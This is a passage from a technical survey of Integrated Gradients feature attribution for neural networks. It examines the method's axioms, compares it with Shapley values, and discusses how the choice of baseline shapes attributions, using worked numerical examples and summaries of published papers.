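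Non-decreasing positivity is easy to accept for input features. If moving a pixel towards its value in the photograph never lowers the score, it would be odd to give that pixel a negative attribution. The axiom is less obvious for units inside a network. The conductance method attributes a prediction to these units by following their activations as the input moves from baseline to photograph, and the activations may both rise and fall. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that non-monotone paths can be useful.

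### What symmetry leaves open

Symmetry preservation requires equal attributions for two features if swapping them never changes the function's output and their values equal each other in both the input and the baseline. For example, suppose a model applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to x₁ + x₂. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), any unequal split between the two features would be arbitrary.

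*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates how the symmetry axiom restricts the path. For F = x₁ × x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the path crosses the unit square, with x₁ on the horizontal axis. The attribution of x₁ is the area under the path, and that of x₂ is the area above it. The path x₂ = x₁² gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, which violates symmetry, while the diagonal gives 1/2 to each.

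A path could also go above the diagonal and then below it, so that the two areas balance. To exclude this, the 2017 proof uses a second symmetric function that changes only on a stretch where the path lies on one side of the diagonal. (The paper's definition of that function assigns two different values to some points, an error that Lerma and Lucas repair.) Two features that start with equal values and end with equal values must therefore stay equal along the whole path.

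But the 2017 proof considers only an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, where every pair of features meets this condition. Lerma and Lucas point out that the path need not be straight when two features have different values. They construct a rule that follows the straight line when two features have matching values and a curve when they don't. For the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 3), their curve is (t + t², 2t + t²). On F = x₁ × x₂, it gives attributions of 19/6 and 17/6, while IG gives 3 and 3. The curve is monotone, its attributions sum to 6, and the symmetry axiom does not apply because the input values 2 and 3 differ.

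When a photograph has a black baseline, all pixels start at the same value, and symmetry requires those with equal final intensities to brighten together. If there are 256 possible intensities, the 150,528 numbers in the image fall into at most 256 groups. Symmetry doesn't determine how the groups brighten relative to one another, so a path that raises the bright pixels first and the dark ones later would satisfy the axiom as well as the straight line does.

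Making the axiom stronger still doesn't single out one method. In the appendix of their later paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn try a version that also covers features with unequal values. It requires that swapping the values of two interchangeable features, in both the input and the baseline, also swaps their attributions. A method can satisfy this by using a crooked path for one pair of input and baseline and the mirror image of that path for the swapped pair.

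Lerma and Lucas admit that their curve is artificial and see no reason to use it instead of the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued for the straight line because it is the simplest path one can define. That is a sensible reason to use it, but a weaker one than a proof that every other path breaks an axiom.

All path methods satisfy the same four axioms, which has made it easy to propose new paths. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that replacing the straight line with another path preserves every axiom except possibly symmetry. *Causal Integrated Gradients* satisfies most of its axioms because it is a path method. *IG2* (2024), which builds its path from the model's gradients, describes the uniqueness of path methods only as something earlier papers "claimed".

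### Kinks along the path

Lerma and Lucas also corrected the proof of completeness. The 2017 paper requires the network's function to be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, which is not enough. Cantor's staircase is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere. IG would therefore attribute 0 to its single input, even though the output changes by 1.

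Their version of the theorem requires the function to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. This condition excludes the staircase. The function must also be differentiable at almost every point of the path. Differentiability at almost every point of the input space is not enough, because a path is thin enough to lie entirely within the exceptions.

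IG is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The function has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, and the whole straight-line path lies on that kink, so neither partial derivative exists at any point along it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats kinks as harmless because isolated points on the path can be ignored, but that works only when the path crosses a kink rather than running along it.

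Software will still return numbers, but they may depend on how the function is coded. A programmer can write the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ or as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. If the software takes the derivative of a ReLU at zero to be 0, as libraries commonly do, the first version gives (0, 1) and the second gives (1, 0). Each result violates symmetry, and the difference between them violates implementation invariance. Replacing the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation to it, gives (1/2, 1/2) in both versions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the attributions for such smooth approximations converge to those of the original network when the parts of the line that lie on kinks have total length zero, as when the line meets kinks only at isolated points.

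### Four sets of axioms that do lead to IG

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then found four sets of axioms that do single out IG. All the results apply only where IG is defined.

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Methods that follow a single monotone path | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
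| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, smooth functions only | Linearity, a rule for monomials, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, provided that the input, baseline and model change to match. For example, a prediction based on temperature should have the same explanation in Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the earlier example of Celsius and kelvin, the attributions changed because the baseline stayed at 0 on both scales instead of being converted.

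For a path method, the axiom means that all paths have the same shape once each feature is rescaled separately. If a baseline and input differ in every feature, this rescaling can turn them into (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1). Symmetry forces the path between those two points to be the diagonal, which remains a straight line when it is stretched back to the original points. The curve of Lerma and Lucas violates the axiom. When the two features are measured in units that turn the input (2, 3) into (1, 1), their rule follows a straight line and gives 3 and 3 instead of 19/6 and 17/6.

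Of the extra axioms, affine scale invariance transfers best to machine learning. Ages, distances and blood pressures have arbitrary units, and few people would want an explanation to change with the units. But the theorem that uses this axiom considers only methods that follow a single path. The Shapley value also satisfies symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance, and the theorem excludes it only because it averages several paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the restriction on the grounds that a single path takes less computation, a practical reason that has no bearing on which division of credit is right.

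Proportionality excludes the Shapley value. It requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) illustrate the conflict in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* with the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), where the output is 216. IG gives attributions of 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

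Together with linearity, proportionality also determines the attributions for functions that don't depend only on the sum. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²]. At the input (2, 3), (x₁ + x₂)² is 25, and proportionality assigns 10 to x₁ and 15 to x₂. The other two squares each involve a single feature, so 4 is attributed to x₁ and 9 to x₂. Subtracting these leaves 6 for each feature, and halving gives 3 each, the same as IG.

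The usual argument for proportionality comes from investment. If the return depends only on the total invested, each investor should get a share in proportion to their investment, because every dollar contributes equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this looks more sensible in cost sharing than in machine learning. It would suit a model whose inputs are amounts of the same thing, such as a household's spending in each month of a year, but not a model that adds a patient's age to their blood pressure.

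Symmetric monotonicity is a condition on attribution per unit of change, which is a feature's attribution divided by its change from the baseline. If one function's slope in feature i is no greater than another function's slope in feature j everywhere between baseline and input, then the first function's attribution per unit to i must be no greater than the second's to j. A feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution. The idea goes back to the economist Peyton Young's 1985 characterisation of the Aumann–Shapley rule.

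The axiom requires that a feature get more credit in a model where its effect is stronger, which is appealing in any field. It also compares different features in different models. This is reasonable for two pixels, which share a scale, but harder to justify when one feature is a number of years and the other is a dose in milligrams.

The last characterisation starts with monomials, which are products of powers such as x₁³ × x₂. It requires each feature's share to be proportional to its exponent, so x₁ gets three quarters and x₂ one quarter. A Taylor series approximates a smooth function by a sum of monomials, so linearity and a continuity condition extend the rule to all such functions. This explains what IG does with a complicated function if one already finds the rule convincing. It is a weak argument for IG, because the rule just states how IG treats monomials.

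Sundararajan and Najmi had also used proportionality in an earlier attempt. In 2020 they claimed that IG is the only method that satisfies it along with linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance and symmetry, with completeness assumed in the set-up. Their argument turns every attribution problem into the difference between two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and colleagues found that this step fails, because a method can satisfy linearity and affine scale invariance and still assign negative shares of a cost that never falls. Requiring non-decreasing positivity repairs this step too.

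### Where IG and the Shapley value disagree

Choosing among the remaining axioms is largely a choice between IG and the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Points on the straight line between them have the form (α, 3α), so x₁ is the smaller value along the line. The derivative is therefore 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, and IG gives (1, 0). For the Shapley value, features switch one at a time from their baseline value to their input value. The first switch leaves the minimum at 0, and the second raises it to 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2).

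IG credits only the feature that limits the output, since a small increase in x₂ would change nothing. The Shapley value splits the credit equally because the output would be 0 if either feature were 0. Shrikumar and colleagues favour the equal split, which their RevealCancel rule also produces. They call it misleading to assign everything to the smaller input, because its contribution would disappear if the larger input were 0.

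The example also shows that IG can give zero attribution to a feature the function depends on, as it does to x₂ in the minimum. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* describes sensitivity as a guarantee that every feature the model depends on gets a non-zero attribution. The 2017 axiom is much weaker, since it covers only inputs that differ from the baseline in one feature.

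IG behaves badly here when the two inputs are nearly equal. With x₂ fixed at 3, raising x₁ from 2 to 4 raises the output from 2 to 3, but IG's attribution to x₁ falls from 2 to 0 because x₂ is now the smaller value. The Shapley value for x₁ rises from 1 to 1.5. IG violates a property that economists call demand monotonicity, which says that if the function never falls as a feature increases, increasing that feature should not reduce its attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi cite a theorem that, for cost sharing, the Shapley method is the only one to satisfy this property along with completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance. Their uniqueness claim for IG uses the same axioms, except that proportionality replaces demand monotonicity.

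The jump can also occur with functions other than the minimum. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG's attributions may not be Lipschitz continuous in the input when a network contains ReLUs or maxima. If the network's gradient is itself Lipschitz continuous, they prove a limit on how fast the attributions can change.

A function with very unequal exponents makes IG look better. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2). The Shapley value gives each feature half of the output, because the output is 0 if either feature stays at its baseline. IG gives 100/101 to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂. They call the equal division naive, since the calculation multiplies by x₁ a hundred times and by x₂ once.

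Symmetric monotonicity leads to IG's answer in one step. The slope of this function in x₂ is x₁¹⁰⁰. The function x₁¹⁰¹/101 has the same slope in x₁ and depends only on x₁, so x₁ gets its full output at the input, 2¹⁰¹/101. Both features move by 2, so the axiom requires x₂ to get the same amount in the original function. By completeness, x₁ gets the rest.

The equal division is still defensible for someone who wants to know what happens when a feature is entirely missing, because removing either x₁ or x₂ reduces the output to zero. IG instead measures the effect of small changes made to both features together. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two rules by dividing each feature's change into m steps and applying the Shapley value to the steps. The result is the ordinary Shapley value at m = 1 and approaches IG as m grows. For x₁² × x₂ at (1, 1), the share of x₂ is 1/2 with one step and 5/12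 with two, and it approaches IG's 1/3 with more steps.

There are also practical arguments for IG. Switching features one at a time, even in a single order, takes one run of the network per feature, or 10,000 runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. The intermediate images mix black pixels with pixels from the photograph, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such inputs could produce artefacts. The images on IG's path are dimmed copies of the photograph, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider more realistic.

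Their paper also contains a slip that shows how much Shapley values depend on the way a feature is removed. For the minimum of x₁ and x₂ at (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0), it reports Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but its own definition gives 1/2 and 1/2. The printed values result from dropping an absent feature from the minimum instead of setting it to 0. Then x₁ alone gives 5, x₂ alone gives 1, and adding x₂ to x₁ lowers the minimum by 4.

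Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do not expect a single best attribution method to emerge. They point to cost sharing, where it is already established that no rule has every desirable property. They suggest using IG where its distinctive axioms suit the application, and expect other axioms to favour other methods elsewhere.

### The baseline in the theorems

Each of these theorems takes the baseline as given. The axioms restrict how a method divides the difference between two outputs, and they apply equally to any baseline. Only affine scale invariance relates attributions at different baselines, and there the second baseline is just the first in new units. Proportionality is stated for a baseline of zero, but affine scale invariance lets one move that zero anywhere. In cost sharing the axioms don't need to select a baseline, because it is always zero demand, but for a network someone has to choose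 it.

The monomial rule applies to powers of each feature's distance from the baseline, so the same function expands into different monomials when the baseline moves. With baseline (0, 0), x₁ × x₂ is a single monomial, which IG divides equally between the features. With baseline (1, 1), the product expands to (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1) + 1. At the input (2, 3), the first term is 2, which IG divides equally, and the next two terms add 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The attributions are therefore 2 and 3, as in the earlier calculation by hand.

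Changing the baseline can affect the attributions more than replacing IG with the Shapley value. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), IG with baseline (0, 0) attributes the whole change in output to x₁. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, only x₂ differs between baseline and input, and its rise from 0 to 3 raises the minimum from 0 to 1. IG and the Shapley value then both attribute the whole change to x₂. The change in output is 1 with either baseline, and all four sets of axioms allow both attributions.

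## The baseline as absence of signal

The axioms allow any baseline, so Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) need other reasons for choosing one. They want it to represent the absence of the input's features, which later authors call missingness. Their advice takes up a single paragraph, and most later proposals for a baseline are either extensions of it or objections to it.

### What the 2017 paper asks for

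"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" first recommends checking that the network's score at the baseline is near zero, so that the attributions add up to almost the whole prediction. This check is not enough, because it can be passed by an adversarial example, an input with a tiny, carefully chosen change that alters the network's output. For example, a photograph of a microscope could be perturbed until its score for "elephant" is zero. If this were the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, some of the attributions would reflect the baseline instead of the elephant. Even an unaltered photograph of a microscope would probably pass, since a network with 1,000 labels gives most photographs a score near zero for "elephant".

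"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" requires the baseline to convey "a complete absence of signal", so that the attributions reflect only features of the input. According to the paper, a black image meets this condition because it contains no objects. The paper acknowledges that an image of random noise meets it too, but prefers black because it may show edges more cleanly. Cleaner edges would improve the pictures, but they are not evidence of how the network treats black.

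For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a baseline of zeros in place of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode words. This baseline is not a valid input, because no real sentence is encoded as all zeros. The paper justifies it on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so in the limit an unimportant word would have an embedding of zero. This argument depends on how training changes the numbers, whereas the argument for black images depends on what people see as empty.

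### A zero score leaves many baselines

The function F = x₁ × x₂ shows how little the first criterion settles. The product is 0 whenever either feature is 0, so every point on the two axes passes. For the input (2, 3), four of these points give the following attributions:

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
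| (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| (4, 0) | 0 | −3 | 9 |

From (1, 0), the points on the line are (1 + α, 3α). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 3α, which averages 3/2, and x₁ changes by 1, so x₁ gets an attribution of 1.5. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 1 + α, which averages 3/2, and x₂ changes by 3, so x₂ gets 4.5. From (0, 1), the points are (2α, 1 + 2α). The average derivatives are 2 and 1, and both features change by 2, so the attributions are 4 and 2. Every axiom holds for both baselines, yet x₂ gets three times the attribution of x₁ from (1, 0) and half of it from (0, 1).

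A baseline of (a, 0) gives x₁ an attribution of 3 − 1.5a and x₂ the rest of the 6, so we can get any division by choosing a.

Whether (0, 0) is the only input free of signal depends on what the features mean. Suppose x₁ is the price of a product, x₂ is the quantity sold, and F is the revenue. A quantity of 0 means no sales, but a price of 0 means that the shop is giving the product away. If the usual price is 1, then (1, 0) represents "nothing happened" better than (0, 0), but we can't tell this from F alone.

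The choice of baseline also matters for real networks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that, on 500 ImageNet photographs, IG scored 0.156 on one test of attribution quality with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

### Features that already have the baseline's value

The formula for IG gives zero attribution to a feature that already has its baseline value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) explores what this means for images. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no attribution, even though they make up much of the animal. A white baseline has the same effect on white objects, as does a baseline of any other single colour on objects of that colour.

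Their other example is a model that predicts a patient's risk from measurements including blood sugar, and has correctly learned that very low levels are dangerous. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal. But with a baseline of all zeros, that reading gets an attribution of 0 because it equals the baseline.

Sturmfels and colleagues also answer this objection. The baseline is supposed to represent missing features, so a zero attribution is the intended result. Nobody would want a method to highlight missing features as important.

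This reply doesn't work for blood sugar, because a reading of 0 is different from having no reading. But the 2017 criteria would probably rule out a baseline that includes a blood sugar of 0. If the model has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous, its predicted risk at that baseline should be high, so the baseline would fail the near-zero check.

The check does not help with the whale, because a black image normally passes it. A two-pixel model, F = x₁ × (1 − x₂), shows the problem. Here 0 is black and 1 is white, so the model detects a bright pixel next to a dark one. It gives the input (1, 0) a score of 1.

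| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Attribution to the bright pixel | Attribution to the dark pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Black and white baselines both score 0 and contain no edge, but they give all the credit to opposite pixels. With a black baseline, the dark pixel gets zero attribution. This is right in a narrow sense, because a pixel that doesn't change between baseline and input cannot account for a change in the score. But the model does rely on the dark pixel, since brightening it fully would reduce the score from 1 to 0. A user would therefore be wrong to take zero attribution to mean that the network ignored the pixel. A mid-grey baseline treats the two pixels equally, but it already produces a quarter of the input's score, and any pixel that is mid-grey in the input gets zero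 attribution.

The same problem arises with yes-or-no features, where 1 means something is present and 0 means it is absent. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* that a zero baseline gives every absent thing an attribution of 0. A bank's model may well lower its estimate of an applicant's risk because the applicant has no previous default on record, but an explanation with this baseline could never show that.

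### Shifting all the inputs

What zero represents depends on how the data is encoded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then built a second for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0.

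The second network has the same weights w as the first. Only the constants b in the first layer differ, and they cancel the shift m:

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

For a shifted image x + m, the first layer computes w·(x + m) + b₂, which equals w·x + b₁. The two networks therefore give the same outputs and gradients for corresponding images, and both classify 98.3 percent of digits correctly.

With an all-zero baseline, IG gave different attributions for the two networks because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. IG therefore compared the digit with a black image in one case and a white image in the other. With a black baseline, which Kindermans and colleagues set to the lowest pixel value in the data, the attributions were the same.

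They then tried shifts that vary from pixel to pixel. When they added a checkerboard pattern to every image, the first layer could cancel it as before. Neither the all-zero baseline nor the uniform black one contained the pattern, so it remained in the difference between image and baseline and appeared in the attributions. They also calculated a shift designed to make the product of gradient and input for one digit look like a hand-drawn cat, limiting it to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. The cat also appeared in IG's attributions with both baselines.

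All these failures disappear if the baseline shifts with the data. The second network computes f₂(z) = f₁(z − m). Adding m to both the input and the baseline adds m to every point between them, and f₂ has the same gradient at each shifted point as f₁ has at the original. The difference between input and baseline also stays the same, so the attributions are identical for any m, including the cat. Affine scale invariance requires the baseline to be transformed with the input, as in the earlier example of Celsius and kelvin. The experiment is therefore evidence against defining the baseline as a fixed number, not against IG. A baseline defined as the average training image, for instance, would follow any constant shift automatically.

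In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) repeated the experiment and also shifted the zero baseline. This restored the original attributions when the shift was the same for every pixel. Tan reports that it failed for a cross-shaped shift, and concludes that such a shift produces an entirely new model. This contradicts the algebra, as long as the first layer cancels the cross. Tan plots the network's uncertainty on images of uniform brightness and finds no matching stretch of the curve after the shift. But the matching baseline contains a cross, so it could not appear on that curve. The failure must have come from some detail of how the experiment was run.

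Encoding also matters in practice. As a routine step before training, Tan rescaled MNIST so that its values ran from −0.42 to 2.82. On that scale an all-zero image is dark grey, 13 percent of the way from black to white. A programmer who assumes that a baseline of zeros is black would compare inputs with dark grey instead, and the completeness check would not reveal the mistake.

### Other images in place of black

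Sturmfels and colleagues considered several alternatives to a uniform-colour baseline. The maximum distance baseline sets each pixel to the valid value farthest from its own, so bright pixels become black and dark ones become white. Every pixel then changes by at least half the range, and none gets zero attribution just because its colour matches the baseline. In the two-pixel example, this baseline is (0, 1), which scores 0 and gives each pixel an attribution of 1/2.

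But the baseline is now a reversed copy of the input. If the model detects contrast in either direction, with F = (x₁ − x₂)², the input and the baseline both score 1, and IG attributes zero to both pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues object that such a baseline contains a lot of information about the image and so cannot represent missing information. Tan makes the same objection and notes that the outlines of objects remain visible in the baseline.

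When the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, absence means a loss of detail. Sturmfels and colleagues took the idea from Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, who had used blurring to delete parts of an image, and they find it close to what people mean by missing visual information. But blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so smooth areas of any colour get little attribution, while edges and texture get more. The user also has to choose how much to blur. A light blur leaves the object recognisable, and the score at the baseline may stay high.

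Random noise contains no object, and the 2017 paper had already accepted it as an alternative to black. With noise, a pixel may receive little attribution because its baseline value happens to be close to its own. If each baseline value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, a mid-range pixel value has a one in ten chance of differing from its baseline by no more than 5 percent of the range. In an image with 150,528 such values, that would affect about 15,000 of them, and a different 15,000 with each new draw. Another option is to add noise to the photograph itself, but weak noise leaves the object visible, and very strong noise amounts to replacing the image with random pixels. Averaging over many draws reduces the effect of chance but replaces the single baseline with a distribution of baselines.

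The average of the training data is another possible baseline. Izzo and colleagues note that it is the same as the all-zero baseline when the features are standardised to have a mean of zero. Using it assumes that an average value carries no information, and any feature with an average value gets zero attribution. The average of a yes-or-no feature is a number such as 0.3, which no real case has.

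### Baselines chosen by the model's output

Tan observes that "uninformative" can mean uninformative to people, to the model, or with respect to the data. Black, blurred and random images are uninformative to people, but a black image would be highly informative to a model trained to tell black images from white ones. Several proposed methods therefore search for an input for which the model's output favors no class.

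"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" describes the prediction at a good baseline as "neutral" and elsewhere recommends a score near zero. With 1,000 labels, these criteria nearly agree, because a network that scores every label equally gives each one 0.001. They conflict when the only labels are "diseased" and "healthy", because a neutral prediction gives each label 0.5, while a score near zero for "diseased" is a confident prediction that the patient is healthy.

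Izzo and colleagues argue that the baseline should lie at the threshold where the user's decision changes. If a bank refuses loans when the predicted risk of default exceeds 0.5, and an applicant's risk is 0.9, the attributions divide the 0.4 by which the applicant is over the threshold. (They use Shapley values, but the baseline has the same role there as in IG.)

With more than one continuous feature, infinitely many inputs have a predicted risk of 0.5. Requiring a "fair" baseline, which puts every feature at a comparable point in its own distribution, narrows the choice. Suppose that debt raises the predicted risk and income lowers it. A fair baseline might put debt at its 30th percentile and income at its 70th, or debt at its 60th and income at its 40th. As debt's percentile rises from 0 to 100 and income's falls from 100 to 0, the predicted risk rises continuously from its lowest value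 to its highest, so it must pass through 0.5.

The argument assumes that features have continuous distributions, which excludes yes-or-no features. It also assumes that each feature always pushes the model's output in the same direction. A network with a single layer of weights satisfies the second assumption, but deeper networks generally don't. For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues treat every unit as a small single-layer model and work backwards from the output, finding baselines for each unit. With ten units in each hidden layer, two hidden layers need 100 baselines and three need 1,000. The number of baselines grows exponentially with depth, and there is no longer a single comparison input that a person could look at. In their tests of how well each baseline ranked the features, the neutral baseline did best on credit card data but came third on synthetic data.

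Tan proposes the input at which the model's prediction has maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the labels:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of label k, and H is largest when all labels are equally likely. To find the baseline, one starts from some image and repeatedly adjusts it to raise H. The same baseline works for every prediction the model makes, which avoids the main fault of the maximum distance baseline.

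Tan tested the idea on artificial data in which only some features determined the label, so the correct explanation was known. IG came closest to it when the baseline was near the point of maximum entropy. The main results explain the input in which all features are 0. This puts the zero baseline at an extreme disadvantage, because IG with that baseline gives every feature an attribution of zero, but Tan reports the same pattern for other inputs. For MNIST, nobody knows the correct explanation, so Tan used a weighted vote among 17 attribution methods, including IG itself, which makes the agreement there weaker evidence.

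Maximum entropy also doesn't determine a single image. For the 2017 image classifier, requiring equal scores for 1,000 labels imposes 999 conditions on 150,528 input values, which would normally leave enormously many solutions. The solution a search finds depends on where it starts. Some solutions may look like photographs with an imperceptible perturbation, and these are the adversarial baselines that Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to exclude.

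*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions that narrow the choice of baseline for binary classifiers. The baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where both labels have a probability of 0.5. It should lie within the range of the training data, because the network's behaviour is unreliable elsewhere. It should also be the closest such point to the input, so that the line between them doesn't cross the boundary again and pick up gradients from an unrelated part of the boundary.

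Their search starts at the input and steps towards a randomly chosen training example of the label that currently has the lower probability. It repeats this, with smaller steps as the prediction nears 0.5, until it reaches the boundary. Running the search many times gives a sample of boundary points, from which the user picks the closest. They tested it only on synthetic data. The most complex dataset consisted of simulated brain images in which 53 of the 5,290 pixels were informative.

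Morasso and colleagues count it as a success that their baseline made all the attributions positive, when other baselines gave a mixture of signs. But the positive signs follow largely from the geometry. The shortest line to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, and so does the gradient there. Each feature's change therefore has the same sign as its derivative at the baseline, and their product is positive. Because the sign carries no information when every attribution is positive, Morasso and colleagues recommend examining the average gradient and the distance separately.

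A more serious difficulty is that every input to a linear model gets the same percentage attributions, because the shares are always proportional to the squares of the coefficients. Suppose the score is 2x₁ + x₂ and the boundary is at 5. The inputs (4, 2) and (2, 6) both score 10. Their closest boundary points are (2, 1) and (0, 5), and in both cases the attributions are 4 and 1. The explanation then describes the model and hardly the individual case. It also depends on the units. If someone measures x₁ in units twice as large, its coefficient becomes 4 and the ratio changes from 4:1 to 16:1, because "closest" has no fixed meaning when the features have different units. IG satisfies affine scale invariance for a given baseline, but choosing the closest boundary point as the baseline breaks it.

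Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define the baseline only by its prediction, which should give every label equal probability. Their algorithm changes the input step by step to make the prediction more even and uses the final image as the baseline, so each input has its own. The algorithm may stop before the prediction is fully even, and completeness holds only for the image it reaches. Small, speckled changes can alter a prediction without looking meaningful to a person, so the method includes penalties that keep the image smooth. Limiting the size of each step made the sum of the attributions more accurate but left the final prediction further from even. The penalties and the step limit therefore help determine the baseline, even though users no longer choose it directly.

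### Choosing the baseline without looking at the output

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) reject the near-zero criterion altogether. Their main example is DETR, which finds objects in an image and returns a box and a score for each. When they gave it a completely black image, it still returned boxes and scores. A near-zero output also makes little sense for a box, because a coordinate of zero is the edge of the image. They think the criterion seemed to work in 2017 only because image classifiers convert their outputs into probabilities, which pushes most scores close to zero.

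One proposal is to let the user choose any baseline input, run the network on it, and accept whatever output results. The attributions then explain only the difference between that output and the output for the actual input. For a DETR box with a black image as the baseline, they explain how far each side of the box moved from where the network put it for the black image. This is consistent with completeness, which does not require the baseline's score to be zero.

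Cui and Fan's rule also extends to attributions for a network's internal layers. Some methods implicitly compare a layer's activations with zero, but there may be no image that produces all-zero activations. Cui and Fan instead run the baseline image through the network and use the resulting activations, so the comparison always refers to a real input.

Their default baseline is still an all-zero image. They argue that people and models both understand images through pixel values, for which zero is the natural starting point, much as the road is for measuring a car's speed. The experiment by Kindermans and colleagues is evidence against this for models, since it shows that a network can work equally well on data where zero means white. Cui and Fan judge attributions by how closely their sum matches the difference in output, but this is the completeness check, which cannot favour one baseline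 over another.

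## Averaging over many baselines

With a single baseline, IG gives zero attribution to any feature whose value matches the baseline's. Averaging IG over many baselines avoids this, because a pixel that matches one baseline will differ from others. The average compares the input with a baseline distribution, which is a probability distribution over inputs, instead of with one baseline.

For the two-pixel model F = x₁ × (1 − x₂) and the input (1, 0), a black baseline gives all the credit to the bright pixel and a white baseline gives it all to the dark one, so averaging them gives each pixel 1/2. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages black and white baselines in this way. But equal weights are also a choice. If black has weight p and white has weight 1 − p, the bright pixel gets p and the dark pixel gets 1 − p, so the split depends entirely on the weights.

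### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed drawing the baselines from the training data. Their method, expected gradients, is the average of IG over a distribution D of baselines:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))]

E stands for the average over baselines x′ drawn from D and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To estimate it, one picks a random training example and a random α, computes the gradient at the point a fraction α of the way from the example to the input, and multiplies it by the input minus the example. One then averages the results over many such samples. Each sample needs only one gradient, because the method doesn't require computing the full integral for each baseline.

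Erion and colleagues needed a method that took little compute because they used attributions during training, for instance to penalise an image network when neighbouring pixels got very different attributions. IG would require tens or hundreds of extra gradients for every example at every step. With expected gradients, one sample per example was enough, since the errors average out over many training steps.

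Explaining one prediction of a finished network takes many more samples. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports that expected gradients needs more samples than IG to converge, because it averages over baselines as well as along the path. In the two-pixel example, with black and white equally likely, every sample gives either (1, 0) or (0, 1). After 100 samples, the bright pixel's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.05 around the correct value of 0.5. Reducing that to 0.005 takes 10,000 samples. The completeness check does not reveal this error, because the attributions sum to exactly 1 in every sample.

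Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG on 18 tests of attribution quality, using synthetic data with correlated features. They found that expected gradients scored higher on 17 of the tests and called this result significant. But the margins were small (3.731 against 3.667 on the first test), and the significance test assumes that the 18 tests are independent, when they are variations on one procedure applied to the same data.

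For a linear model, expected gradients gives the same attributions as IG with the average input as its baseline. Both assign feature i the attribution βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ is its average in the data. The two methods can differ only when the model is nonlinear.

### Noise as a baseline, and SmoothGrad

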